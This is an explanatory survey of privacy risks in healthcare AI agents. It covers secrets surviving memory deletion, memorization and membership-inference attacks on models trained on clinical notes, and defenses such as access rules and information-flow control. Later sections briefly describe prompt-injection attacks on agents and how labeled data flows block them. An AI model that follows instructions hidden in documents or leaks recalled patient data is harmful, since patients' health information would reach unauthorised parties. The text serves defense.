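Deleting a record may leave its contents in a summary that the agent wrote earlier. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent a made-up secret, building a summary of its memory, deleting the original record and then asking for the secret. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the secret. With Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, one direct question recovered the secret in 136 of 200 cases, compared with none for the matched agent.

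This result follows partly from the test's design, because the summary joined the original records word for word. In a second, harder test, no complete copy of the secret remained, only its parts in separate records and a rule for joining them. Three small models still reconstructed the secret in 62 to 99 percent of cases. When one part was missing, they never recovered the whole secret but often revealed the remaining parts.

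Medical facts can also survive deletion in pieces. If Rosa Lindt asks the clinic to delete a note of her diagnosis, the agent may still have one memory that names her medication and another that names her specialist, and a model might infer the diagnosis from them. Saleh and colleagues tested artificial codes, so they didn't measure how often a model would make that kind of inference.

Recovery fell to zero when the program deleted or rebuilt every summary that had used the deleted record. This requires a complete list of which records went into each summary, which the experiment was designed to have. An agent can also save a recovered secret again. Qwen had recovered the secret in 76 cases. In a new session, it could recall the secret in 64 of them without having saved it again, and in all 76 after saving it.

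Commercial assistants are harder to study because outsiders can't see how they store data. Jarin and colleagues first deleted the chats but kept the saved memories, and asked the assistants about each fact. They then deleted both, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows how often the assistants gave the correct fact. "Pasted text" means the researchers pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember this". The two Replika figures before deletion are calculated from the published averages.

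| Assistant | Ordinary chats, memories kept | Ordinary chats, everything deleted | Pasted text, memories kept | Pasted text, everything deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

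Deletion worked well for Claude and for Gemini after ordinary chats, but had little effect on ChatGPT, which still disclosed a history of ulcerative colitis. For Copilot, deletion made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after pasted text. The test used only two fictional people, so it is hard to know why.

The audit used deliberately unusual facts, which makes lucky guesses less likely. But 48 hours may be too short a wait, because OpenAI warns on its memory help page that deletion can take time to spread through its systems and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The audit therefore shows what a user might encounter two days later, but it can't establish what a company keeps permanently.

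Users may also not know what there is to delete. After ordinary chats, asking the assistants about individual facts revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the 83 facts than their memory pages showed. Gemini and Copilot showed none of them.

### Separate stores for patients and purposes

A separate store for each user prevents one person's search from returning another person's records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called MemLeak in which a shared search returned another person's records. Splitting the store by user, filtering records by owner, or checking the owner of each retrieved record could block the leak.

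In a clinic, an agent should keep a separate memory store for each patient rather than for each user. Dr. Amari has hundreds of patients, and a single store for her would let one patient's history come up while she was treating another. Separate stores prevent this, but Lindt's back pain could still enter the agent's context when the receptionist reschedules Lindt's wound check.

Dividing each patient's store by purpose would stop that too. The scheduling agent could read only scheduling notes, and the appeals agent only appeals notes. The clinic could base these divisions on the role policies that HIPAA already requires. Neither kind of division stops an agent from sending a recalled fact to a tool, as Gao and colleagues demonstrated, or from including too many details about the right subject.

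Dividing memory can also make it less useful. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* warns that some memories make sense only alongside others. If one note says that Lindt is allergic to penicillin and another says "avoid it this time as well", an agent that sees only the second can't tell which drug to avoid. Safety information such as allergies should therefore be available for every treatment purpose, preferably from the chart.

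### Expiry and deletion

An expiry date limits the time during which a stored fact can leak. The clinic could delete its notes on Lindt's appeal once the insurer has made a final decision. The clinic would lose less from this than the traveler who needed vaccinations would, because the clinic still has the chart. If an agent needs the therapy dates again, it can look them up under the permissions that apply to the new task.

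Expiry doesn't prevent a leak before the deadline, and it fails if a summary outlasts the record it came from. The program must therefore give anything it derives from several records the earliest of their expiry dates, or rebuild it without the expired record when one of them expires. Expiry also can't remove copies that a tool's owner has already received, or anything that a vendor's model memorized in training.

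Deleting everything derived from a record can destroy a lot of useful memory. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, a system that makes memories derived from a deleted record unreadable. Forgetting 1 percent of the conversation turns erased 73.0 percent of the derived memories when a model had summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8 percent when it had summarized four turns at a time. Scores on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. A clinic that wants to delete records without losing much other memory should therefore save a short note for each task instead of one growing profile of the patient.

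The clinic should also set a note's expiry date by the purpose the note serves, not by how often the agent uses it. Lin and colleagues warn that rules based on frequent or recent use can discard legitimate records. An agent might not need the record of a severe drug reaction for years, and then need it urgently.

### Notes without identifiers

The safest notes contain no patient information, like the earlier note about what proof of therapy an insurer accepts. But the program has to check such notes before using them for other patients, because a lesson drawn from one patient's case may still describe that patient.

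Some notes have to refer to a person. Lin and colleagues describe MemPrivacy, a design that replaces sensitive text with placeholders on the user's device and keeps the key there. A remote vendor can then process the memory without seeing the original details. However, the key itself becomes sensitive, and the placeholders, like MINIM's, can hide a value the model needs.

Removing only the identifiers protects less. A rare diagnosis, an age and a date may still identify a patient, as Wang and colleagues found with emergency records. The recipient of a message may also know who it is about. If an agent writes to Lindt's landlord on her behalf, the landlord knows that any health fact in the message is about her, even if the agent's memory never contained her name. This matters because, in the Gemini test, only 10 percent of the identifiers leaked, while nearly every fact in several other categories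 leaked at least once.

### Health spaces in consumer assistants

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space with its own memory. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI said that health conversations could draw on facts from ordinary chats, such as a recent move, but promised that health information would never flow back into those chats. This design stops an assistant from recalling a diagnosis while it writes to a landlord, provided the user mentioned the diagnosis only in the health space.

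OpenAI has since made this separation optional. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated in June 2026, describes both the original space and a newer version whose conversations follow the main account's memory settings. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) reported in July that the health features were moving into everyday conversations. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page current in December 2026, the assistant can use connected health records anywhere in ChatGPT when they are relevant and the user allows it, for example to find a restaurant that suits a person's allergy.

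The connected records don't directly create memories, but conversations about them can if memory is on, so a lab result that a user discusses could become an ordinary memory. Users who want to keep health details out of their general memory can create a project with its own memory, use a temporary chat or turn memory off. Older health chats remain in a project that keeps the original separation. The new default benefits users, as the restaurant example shows, but they now have to set up a protection that the first version provided automatically.

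OpenAI says it runs extra checks before ChatGPT takes an action in another connected service that could disclose health information, and may ask the user to confirm. These checks address leaks through tools, which keeping a separate memory doesn't prevent. Deleting health data takes several steps. Disconnecting a medical record removes the synced data within 30 days but not what is already in the user's chats, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory created from it.

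Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* says that the product's conversations and data are isolated from the general Copilot assistant, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company also promises not to train its models on them. This isolation depends on the software working as intended. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Health Preview Raises Privacy and HIPAA Questions* notes that a bug caused another product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to process emails marked confidential.

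A health space also treats health as a single purpose. If Lindt connected her entire medical history and asked for help with a message to her physical therapist, the barrier around the health space would not separate information about her fertility treatment from information about her back pain.

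## Patient records memorized in model weights

A clinic can delete a note from an agent's memory, which holds it as text in a known place, but a model trained on the note has no matching piece of text to delete. Since 2025, researchers have recovered patients' diagnoses and passages of their notes from models trained on clinical records. In one experiment, they used little more than the details on an appointment reminder. But ordinary use of an agent doesn't train the model, and someone who knows only a patient's age and occupation usually learns nothing about that patient from a model trained on their records.

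### When a patient's data reach the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. When the clinic's agent reads Rosa Lindt's chart, the model uses its weights to compute an answer but doesn't change them. This is called inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. Another clinic that uses the same model a minute later therefore can't get Lindt's diagnosis from it.

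Her data reach the weights only if three more things happen:

1. The clinic or the vendor keeps a log of what the model read or wrote.
2. Someone chooses that log as training data.
3. A training run adjusts the weights so that the model finds the logged text more probable.

A clinic might deliberately train a model on patient records, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular job) on last year's successful appeals. A patient using a consumer chatbot may not realize that their chats can become training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Those chats can include health information and uploaded files. Stanford University (2025) reported that Anthropic had just adopted this default for Claude and let users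 opt out.

Business customers often get different terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (July 2025) lists OpenAI and Google as excluding enterprise data from training. So Lindt's chart is more likely to become training data if she pastes it into a consumer chatbot than if the clinic's agent reads it under a business contract.

### Telling recall from a good guess

Memorization means a model has stored specific training examples in a recoverable form. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, apply a standard definition to patient records. Under this definition, a model has memorized the continuation s of a training record if, given the record's opening p, it produces exactly s by choosing the most probable token at each step.

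A membership test checks only whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to give slightly higher confidence scores to text they trained on, so an attacker can compare scores to infer membership. The usual measure of the test's performance is the AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Membership alone can be sensitive, because being in a cancer model's training data can reveal that a person has cancer.

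A correct answer isn't enough to show memorization. Suppose a model correctly writes that Lindt has a history of depression. The table uses illustrative figures to compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with her notes and one without.

| What the prompt contains | Probability of "depression", trained with her notes | Probability of "depression", trained without them | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
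| Her age and sex | 20% | 20% | Population statistics |
| Her age, sex and antidepressant | 85% | 85% | Medical inference |
| Her name, date of birth and last visit | 90% | 20% | Mostly recall |

Training a second model for every patient takes a lot of computation, so researchers use less demanding comparisons, such as the same model before medical training or similar patients whose records it was not trained on. Some comparison is essential to distinguish memorization from prediction. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given a long opening often completed the rest of a question, whether or not the question had been in their training data.

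Stibbe and colleagues instead attached a random label, A or B, to each patient's record. The label is unrelated to the patient's medical history, so a model can predict it reliably only by memorizing the record. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means complete confidence in the correct label, their model averaged 0.969 for 1,000 training patients and −0.002 for 28,560 others. It often strongly preferred one label for the others too, but chose the wrong label as often as the right one. They deliberately overtrained the model, so the result shows that the test works but doesn't show how much a normal model memorizes.

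### What models reproduce from clinical notes

In 2021, Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words, on hospital notes and failed to extract meaningful patient information from it. But newer models write whole notes, which gives them more opportunity to repeat text from their training data.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, with identifiers left in. They then gave the model the opening of each record and counted the outputs that reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

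| Length of the opening | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The attacker in this test already has part of the record, so the test is a poor model of an attack by a stranger. It does show that fine-tuning increased memorization, because the original model reproduced much less. The fine-tuned model also repeated 3,192 items that the researchers counted as PHI: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. That total is harder to interpret because there is no matching count for the original model, and the paper's example of a name is a doctor's signature on a scan report rather than a patient's name.

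Fine-tuning raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6 to 54.8 percent. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a medical version of Llama 3. Its memorization rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while its accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A developer who stops training when accuracy peaks will therefore still get a model that has memorized some records.

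Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested attackers who had no notes. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices, then asked it to write notes about particular patients. The AUC here measures how well the generated notes distinguish patients with a diagnosis from those without it. The last column subtracts the result for matched patients whose notes weren't in the training data.

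| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, six sensitive diagnoses | Gain from training on the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician and practice location | 0.74 | 0.22 |

An appointment reminder contains most of the details in the last row. The company that texts Rosa Lindt about her visit to Dr. Amari would lack only her date of birth. With these details, 95.9 percent of the generated notes copied at least one passage of 30 tokens or more from the patient's own records, drawing on 2.8 different notes on average. The AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, but 0.58 for depression.

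Several features of the experiment make the risk look larger than it would usually be. Every training patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model was not later trained to refuse such requests. The AUC leaves out generated notes that never mentioned the diagnosis, and only about a third of the notes across all the prompts mentioned HIV. About half of the patients in each test had the diagnosis, but only about 1 percent of the training patients had HIV, so an attacker trying names at random would find far fewer cases. Standard phrases such as "negative for chest pain" made up 36 percent of the copied tokens. Even so, the comparison with matched patients is good evidence that the model memorized information about particular patients.

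### Models trained on coded records

Hospitals also train models on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, with no free text. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) reports six tests on such a model, EHRMamba2, which was trained on de-identified hospital data. The researchers counted a condition as predicted if it appeared in at least 30 percent of the futures the model generated for a patient. Given only a patient's age, the model never predicted a sensitive condition. Given the first 50 codes of a record, it predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients and was correct for 72 percent of them, but it missed 89 percent of the patients who had one.

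Many of the correct predictions may be sound medical inferences. In one case, the model predicted HIV, a reasonable inference from the patient's very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of the futures it generated for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than some falls and a short emergency visit. That prediction looks more like recall, though alcohol is also a common cause of falls.

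Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again to test whether the model was remembering one patient or applying a general pattern. If the prediction disappears after a small change, the model may be remembering one person. In the two examples they show, the prediction stayed much the same for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. This is a weaker check than comparing the result with that of a model that never saw the patient, because disease risk also varies with age.

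The closest matches between generated and real histories were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results. The membership test showed no significant difference between patients in the training data and other patients. Coded records without names give an attacker fewer details to use in a prompt, which may partly explain why these results differ from those of Ronaghi and colleagues.

### Which patients are most exposed

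A few people can face a serious risk even when the average risk is low. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) ran membership tests on Llemr, a model that answers questions about health records, and got an AUC of 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of outside examples, the test caught only 1.46 percent of the training examples.

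Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk for each patient separately. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 diagnostic models on random halves of the patients, then compared models trained on a given patient's data with models trained without it. An attack that inferred whether a patient's data was used in training performed close to chance on average but nearly perfectly for some patients. With skin images, the share of patients for whom the attack's AUC was at least 0.95 rose from zero for a small model to about one in ten for a much larger one.

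Patients from small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed. In emergency department data, the share of patients with Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes, was more than twice as high in the most vulnerable 1 percent of records as in the whole dataset. Black patients were overrepresented by 31 percent and cancer patients by 18 percent. These models classify patients rather than write text, so the figures may not apply to language models, but unusual records are plausibly more vulnerable in both.

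Repetition may also expose people with long illnesses, because clinicians often copy text from one note into the next. In Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment, 37.5 percent of the copied passages that were revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes.

### Removing identifiers and duplicates

De-identifying notes before training would remove most of the details that worked best in that experiment, since an attacker can't ask about Rosa Lindt by name if the model never saw her name with her history. But the protection is incomplete. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that HIPAA's list of identifiers suits tables better than notes, where other details still correlate with a person's identity. Detection software also misses some details. Li and colleagues reviewed 200 outputs by hand and found 30 items that their tool had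 missed, although 23 of these were the patient's gender, which isn't on HIPAA's list.

Removing duplicate text from training data reduces memorization. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports a tenfold reduction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also found a reduction, but not for passages that originally appeared more than about 100 times. Near-copies, such as a note that a doctor copies forward and edits slightly, can also lead to memorization. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), changing four tokens in the repeated copies of a planted passage lowered the AUC of a membership test only from 0.90 to 0.87.

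Agent logs can make the duplication worse. If the scheduling agent opens Lindt's chart and then takes three more turns, a log of full requests contains three copies of the chart, because the program resends it each turn.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, usually by capping each record's influence and adding random noise during training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure. For every set S of possible results:

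P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, including a record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 times as likely when ε = 8.

The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' data had 14 notes each on average. If a developer protects each note with ε = 1, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes weakens to ε = 14, which means that including that patient's notes could change the probability of a given model output by a factor of about 1.2 million. This is a worst case, but Knolle and colleagues found patients for whom attacks exceeded the limit for a single record. They recommend protecting all of a patient's records as one unit.

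The loss of accuracy varies. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compared three private training methods for models that assign diagnosis codes, and favored training a small model on synthetic notes and predictions from a larger, privately trained one. For *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues trained models to draft follow-up plans from German hospital reports. With differential privacy, the output contained over 60 percent fewer names from the reports, but training was unstable. Methods applied after training, such as teaching the model to prefer text with the names masked, gave more consistent results but no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

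Their study also shows why counts of leaked names should be compared with counts from the same model before fine-tuning. Given the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter, a small Llama model produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning on the hospital's reports and 91 times after. For a larger Llama model, the count fell from 83 to 48.

### Keeping data out of the training set

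If the vendor complies, a contract that bars training protects every record the vendor receives without reducing the model's accuracy. This is a better first choice than differential privacy for a clinic that only wants an agent to use its records, because the agent can look up facts when it needs them. But the contract doesn't stop the clinic from fine-tuning a model on its own logs, and it can't remove what a model has already learned.

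Minimizing the context also protects against a broken promise or a later policy change, because nobody can train on data that never entered a log. If the scheduling agent had narrower tools, a log of its task would contain Lindt's name, date of birth and appointment, but not her diagnoses. A model trained on the log might still memorize the visit, which can be sensitive if the clinic treats only one disease.

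This protection covers only what passes through the agent. If the hospital exports whole charts to train a model, limiting what the scheduling agent reads does not protect those charts. If the clinic's agent drafts appeal letters without patients' names, as suggested earlier, the clinic could fine-tune a model on those drafts without exposing it to the names. An unusual medical history in a draft might still identify someone.

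## Access rules and data-flow tracking enforced outside the model

Narrow tools keep a patient's diagnoses out of an agent's context and logs only if the agent can't bypass them. A prompt can't ensure that, because the model may misapply it and an attacker may override it. Several research groups have therefore put the limits in ordinary programs outside the model. Access rules control which records an agent can open, and information-flow control tracks where the data may go afterwards. Both can enforce a written policy more reliably than a prompt, but neither can determine which data a task requires.

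### Rules based on attributes

Under attribute-based access control, a program decides each request by comparing facts about the user, the record, the action and the circumstances with written rules. Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi (2025), in *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare*, built a design for hospital agents around this method. In their notation, a subject s may take action a on a record o only if every condition φ in a policy holds:

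Authorize(s, o, a) ⇔ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

One example policy lets a cardiologist read records with a sensitivity of 2 or lower between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. A rule based only on role couldn't account for the hour or the sensitivity. If no policy matches a request, the program refuses it.

Suppose Rosa Lindt's clinic used this design for her insurance appeal. The billing manager's agent requests a note that reads, "Rosa Lindt, 52, low back pain, completed six weeks of physical therapy in May 2026."

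1. A program between the agent and the records intercepts the request. It adds the manager's role, whether the patient's consent is still active, and how many items of PHI the session has already opened. If a vendor hosts the model, it also checks that the clinic has a valid business associate contract.
2. A second program compares the request with the policies. It finds one that lets billing staff read orthopedic notes during office hours, and allows the request on condition that the system logs the access and removes PHI from the note.
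3. A filter removes the PHI. Fixed patterns find items with a standard format, such as Social Security numbers, and a small language model finds names and other details in prose.
4. The agent's model receives the filtered note and drafts the appeal.
5. The filter checks the draft and removes any PHI that remains.
6. An audit program stores the draft before and after redaction. It also records the access decision in a log protected by cryptographic hashes, which reveal any later change.

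The third step would probably ruin the appeal. In the paper's example, the filter puts four placeholders into "John Smith, 55, diagnosed with NSCLC in 2022", hiding the lung cancer as well as the name. It would also remove "low back pain" from Lindt's note, and the letter has to mention that. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers doesn't include diagnoses, years or most ages, so the filter removes more than de-identification requires. A narrower setting that removes only names and other demographic details would suit the appeal, but Neupane and colleagues describe applying it to the model's output, after the letter is written.

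The design also limits how much a session can read, using a risk score:

risk score = (sum of the sensitivities of the PHI opened) × (number of times the session opened PHI)

Sensitivity is rated from 1 to 5. The program ends the session when the score exceeds 20 for a cardiologist or 10 for a billing clerk. Taken literally, these limits are very tight. A cardiologist who opened three diagnoses rated 3 would score 9 × 3 = 27 and lose access. But a clerk who opened one irrelevant psychiatric diagnosis rated 5 would score only 5 and keep access, because the score measures how much someone has read and how sensitive it was, not whether the task required it.

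### Detection figures and untested parts

Neupane and colleagues tested the filter on 500 hospital discharge summaries containing 2,350 items of PHI. The hospital had already removed the real identifiers, so the researchers had a Llama model fill the gaps with invented ones.

| Method | Flagged items that were PHI | PHI found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed patterns only | 98.2% | 67.3% |
| Language model only | 92.1% | 89.8% |
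| Both | 99.4% | 97.6% |

The combination clearly works better than either method alone. However, the paper reports that only three items of PHI remained, while a detection rate of 97.6 percent would leave about 56. The three may be what was left after the second redaction, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Invented identifiers may also be tidier than those in real notes, which contain nicknames, misspellings and remarks about relatives.

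The access rules gave the right decision in 99.1 percent of 200 simulated requests and took about 12 milliseconds each, a speed that matters for an agent that makes dozens of calls. But the researchers wrote both the rules and the requests, so the test shows only that the program can apply rules. They didn't test whether an agent could still do its job with the filtered notes. They left attacks on the system to future work and describe the design as work in progress.

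### Permissions that record systems already offer

A clinic can base its access control on SMART on FHIR, a standard that many record systems already support. It lets an outside application log in to a record server and receive a token listing its permissions, called scopes. The scope "patient/Observation.rs", for example, lets an application read and search one patient's observations, which include laboratory results and vital signs. The server enforces the scopes, so an agent can't retrieve a type of record that its token doesn't cover, however it is prompted.

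Scopes work well for separating broad jobs. A scheduling agent can have a token for appointments and none for clinical notes. But scopes are much coarser than a single task. *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (2025), a system that helps doctors make decisions, uses SMART on FHIR to log in and then retrieves all of a patient's recent conditions, medications and observations. The tools in *PhysicianBench* follow similar divisions, with separate record types for the problem list, medication orders and clinical notes. The table shows what such divisions would mean for Lindt's appeal.

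| What the appeal needs | Record type the agent must be able to read | What else it could then read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The order for the MRI | Service requests | Every other order and referral, including one to a fertility clinic |
| The diagnosis of back pain | Conditions | Her whole problem list, including depression |
| Notes about her back | Document references | All her clinical notes, including psychiatric ones |

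Newer versions of the standard allow narrower scopes, such as laboratory results only. These help when the server already sorts records into the right categories, but they can't pick out "notes about the back scan" unless someone has marked those notes.

A tool is over-privileged if it can do or return more than its task requires, and a tool that passes on a broad scope will be over-privileged for almost every task. The clinic can fix this with a small program that holds the broad token itself and offers the agent only one function, which returns the notes linked to the denied claim. The function's query would have a fixed filter that the model couldn't widen, unlike the queries that agents wrote for themselves in *FHIR-AgentBench*.

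### Two systems in healthcare companies

The small program protects nothing if the agent can find the token and call the server directly. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security review of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's configuration file contained 12 keys to outside services. Anyone who misdirected that agent could have used those services with all of the keys' permissions, regardless of the limits on the agent's own tools.

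Maiti's design keeps the keys in a separate program, which adds them to approved requests so that the agent never sees them. A network rule limits each agent to a list of permitted destinations. Both measures are sound and apply regardless of what the model decides. But an agent allowed to contact a messaging service can still send it an entire chart, and none of the design's four layers restricts which rows or columns of a database an agent reads. When Maiti wrote, the company had made 90 days of gradual improvements but was still moving to the full design, so there are no figures for the design's effect on patient data.

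*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead applies the control at the end of the process. Agents analyze a claim, and a compliance component then removes identifiers from the finished report. On 100 made-up claims, it removed 280 identifiers: 138 insurer names, 141 claim numbers and one item that matched a pattern for PHI. No identifiers that the scanners could recognize remained.

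This limits who can learn something from the report, but the agents have already read everything by then. It also wouldn't work for an appeal, which has to identify the insurer and the claim. The study does give a little evidence for enforcing rules in code. Only 23 of the 100 reports followed the prompt's instruction to avoid technical jargon, whereas the fixed redaction rules removed every identifier they detected.

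### Labels that stay with the data

Access rules apply when an agent opens a record. Information-flow control continues after that by labeling the data and checking the label whenever the data are about to leave. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Fides, a system of this kind that Costa, Köpf and colleagues built at Microsoft.

A confidentiality label in Fides can be a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

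readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

One label records who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Cara. A second label records whether the data come from a trusted source, which helps defend against prompt injection.

Nobody can yet trace exactly which words in a context influenced a model's output. Fides therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model read. Before a tool call runs, an ordinary program checks that every recipient is on the list of permitted readers for the data in the call.

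Suppose the billing manager types, "Submit the back scan appeal and add a reminder to check on it in two weeks." An outside company runs the clinic's calendar, and the clinic has labelled Lindt's diagnosis so that only the clinic and her insurer may read it. With basic tracking, the task goes as follows.

| Step | Permitted readers of the context afterwards | Result of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
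| The agent reads the manager's request | Clinic, insurer, calendar company | No check needed |
| The agent opens the note with the diagnosis | Clinic, insurer | No check needed |
| The agent sends the appeal to the insurer | Clinic, insurer | Allowed |
| The agent adds "Check on Lindt's back pain appeal" to the calendar | Clinic, insurer | Blocked |
| The agent tries again with "Check on appeal" | Clinic, insurer | Blocked |

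The first calendar entry would have disclosed the diagnosis. The second is harmless, but it inherits the note's label because the model wrote it after reading the note. As an agent reads more, these inherited labels increasingly restrict what it can send and to whom, an effect called label creep.

Fides reduces the problem by hiding restricted data from the model that plans the task. When the chart tool returns the note, a program stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then call a second model, which has no tools, to write the letter from the note. The letter goes into another variable with the same restricted label, and the planning model sends that variable to the insurer without reading it.

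The diagnosis never entered the planning model's context, so that context keeps its original label and the model can write "Check on appeal" to the calendar. If a hidden instruction in a document caused the model to put the note's variable in the calendar entry, the check would block the call. CaMeL, another system from 2025, keeps untrusted data away from its planning model in a similar way, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

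Fides normally checks tool calls but not what the program sends to the model. A clinic whose model runs on a vendor's servers would have to treat the vendor as another reader and check those messages too. Costa and colleagues note that their design allows this.

### What the check guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. It requires that if the tool calls from one agent run were applied to two databases with the same public data but different secrets, the results would look the same to an outsider. In the example, changing Lindt's diagnosis from back pain to cancer couldn't change the text that a given series of calls puts in the calendar.

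This protection holds however the model behaves, which no prompt or training method can guarantee, but it depends on the data being labeled correctly. It also doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of calls, such as a booking with a dialysis transport company. Preventing such inferences would require banning nearly all outside calls once the agent has read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

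The planning model can also send the second model a yes-or-no question about hidden data, such as whether the patient needs a wheelchair. The answer deliberately reveals at most one bit, and a clinic's policy can allow that bit to reach a company that shouldn't see the chart. Even one bit can be sensitive, such as whether the patient has HIV.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and workplace messaging tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them. The agents were based on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

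| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| Fides with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Checks alone halved the number of finished tasks, and hiding data in variables recovered only some of them. But the checks stopped every attack that broke a policy, while 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. With o1, a stronger model, Fides completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, mainly because o1 was better at using variables.

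Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Some banking tasks told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policy forbids for untrusted files. A clinic would have the same difficulty with referral letters, since a letter from another hospital often contains instructions, such as to see the patient within two weeks.

These figures don't transfer directly to patient data. In the tests, Fides hid data only when they came from an untrusted source, never because they were confidential. In a clinic, nearly everything is confidential, so Fides would have to hide much more.

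Tracking can also miss real data flows and flag false ones. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a rival to Fides, tested whether trackers could follow data from where an agent read them to where they ended up. Fides found 54.0 percent of the real flows, and only 50.5 percent of the flows it flagged were real. The test included data that reappear in a later session, where a label helps only if the agent's memory stored it with the data.

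### Reducing label creep

A clinic can limit label creep by dividing work among several agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of agents whose labels could become stricter but never looser. The simulation ran thousands of random tasks of up to 20 tool calls each, without a language model. It measured the share of calls that ran under the sensitive label, since a policy might block those.

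Keeping the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced that share. So did adding agents, although the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Teams that sent everything through a central coordinator did worse, because an agent that relays data also picks up its label. When 4 of the 20 calls in a task were sensitive, about 5 percentage points more of these teams' calls ran under the sensitive label than in a team with direct links. For the appeal, this suggests using one agent to read the chart and another to manage the calendar, with no shared coordinator that sees both.

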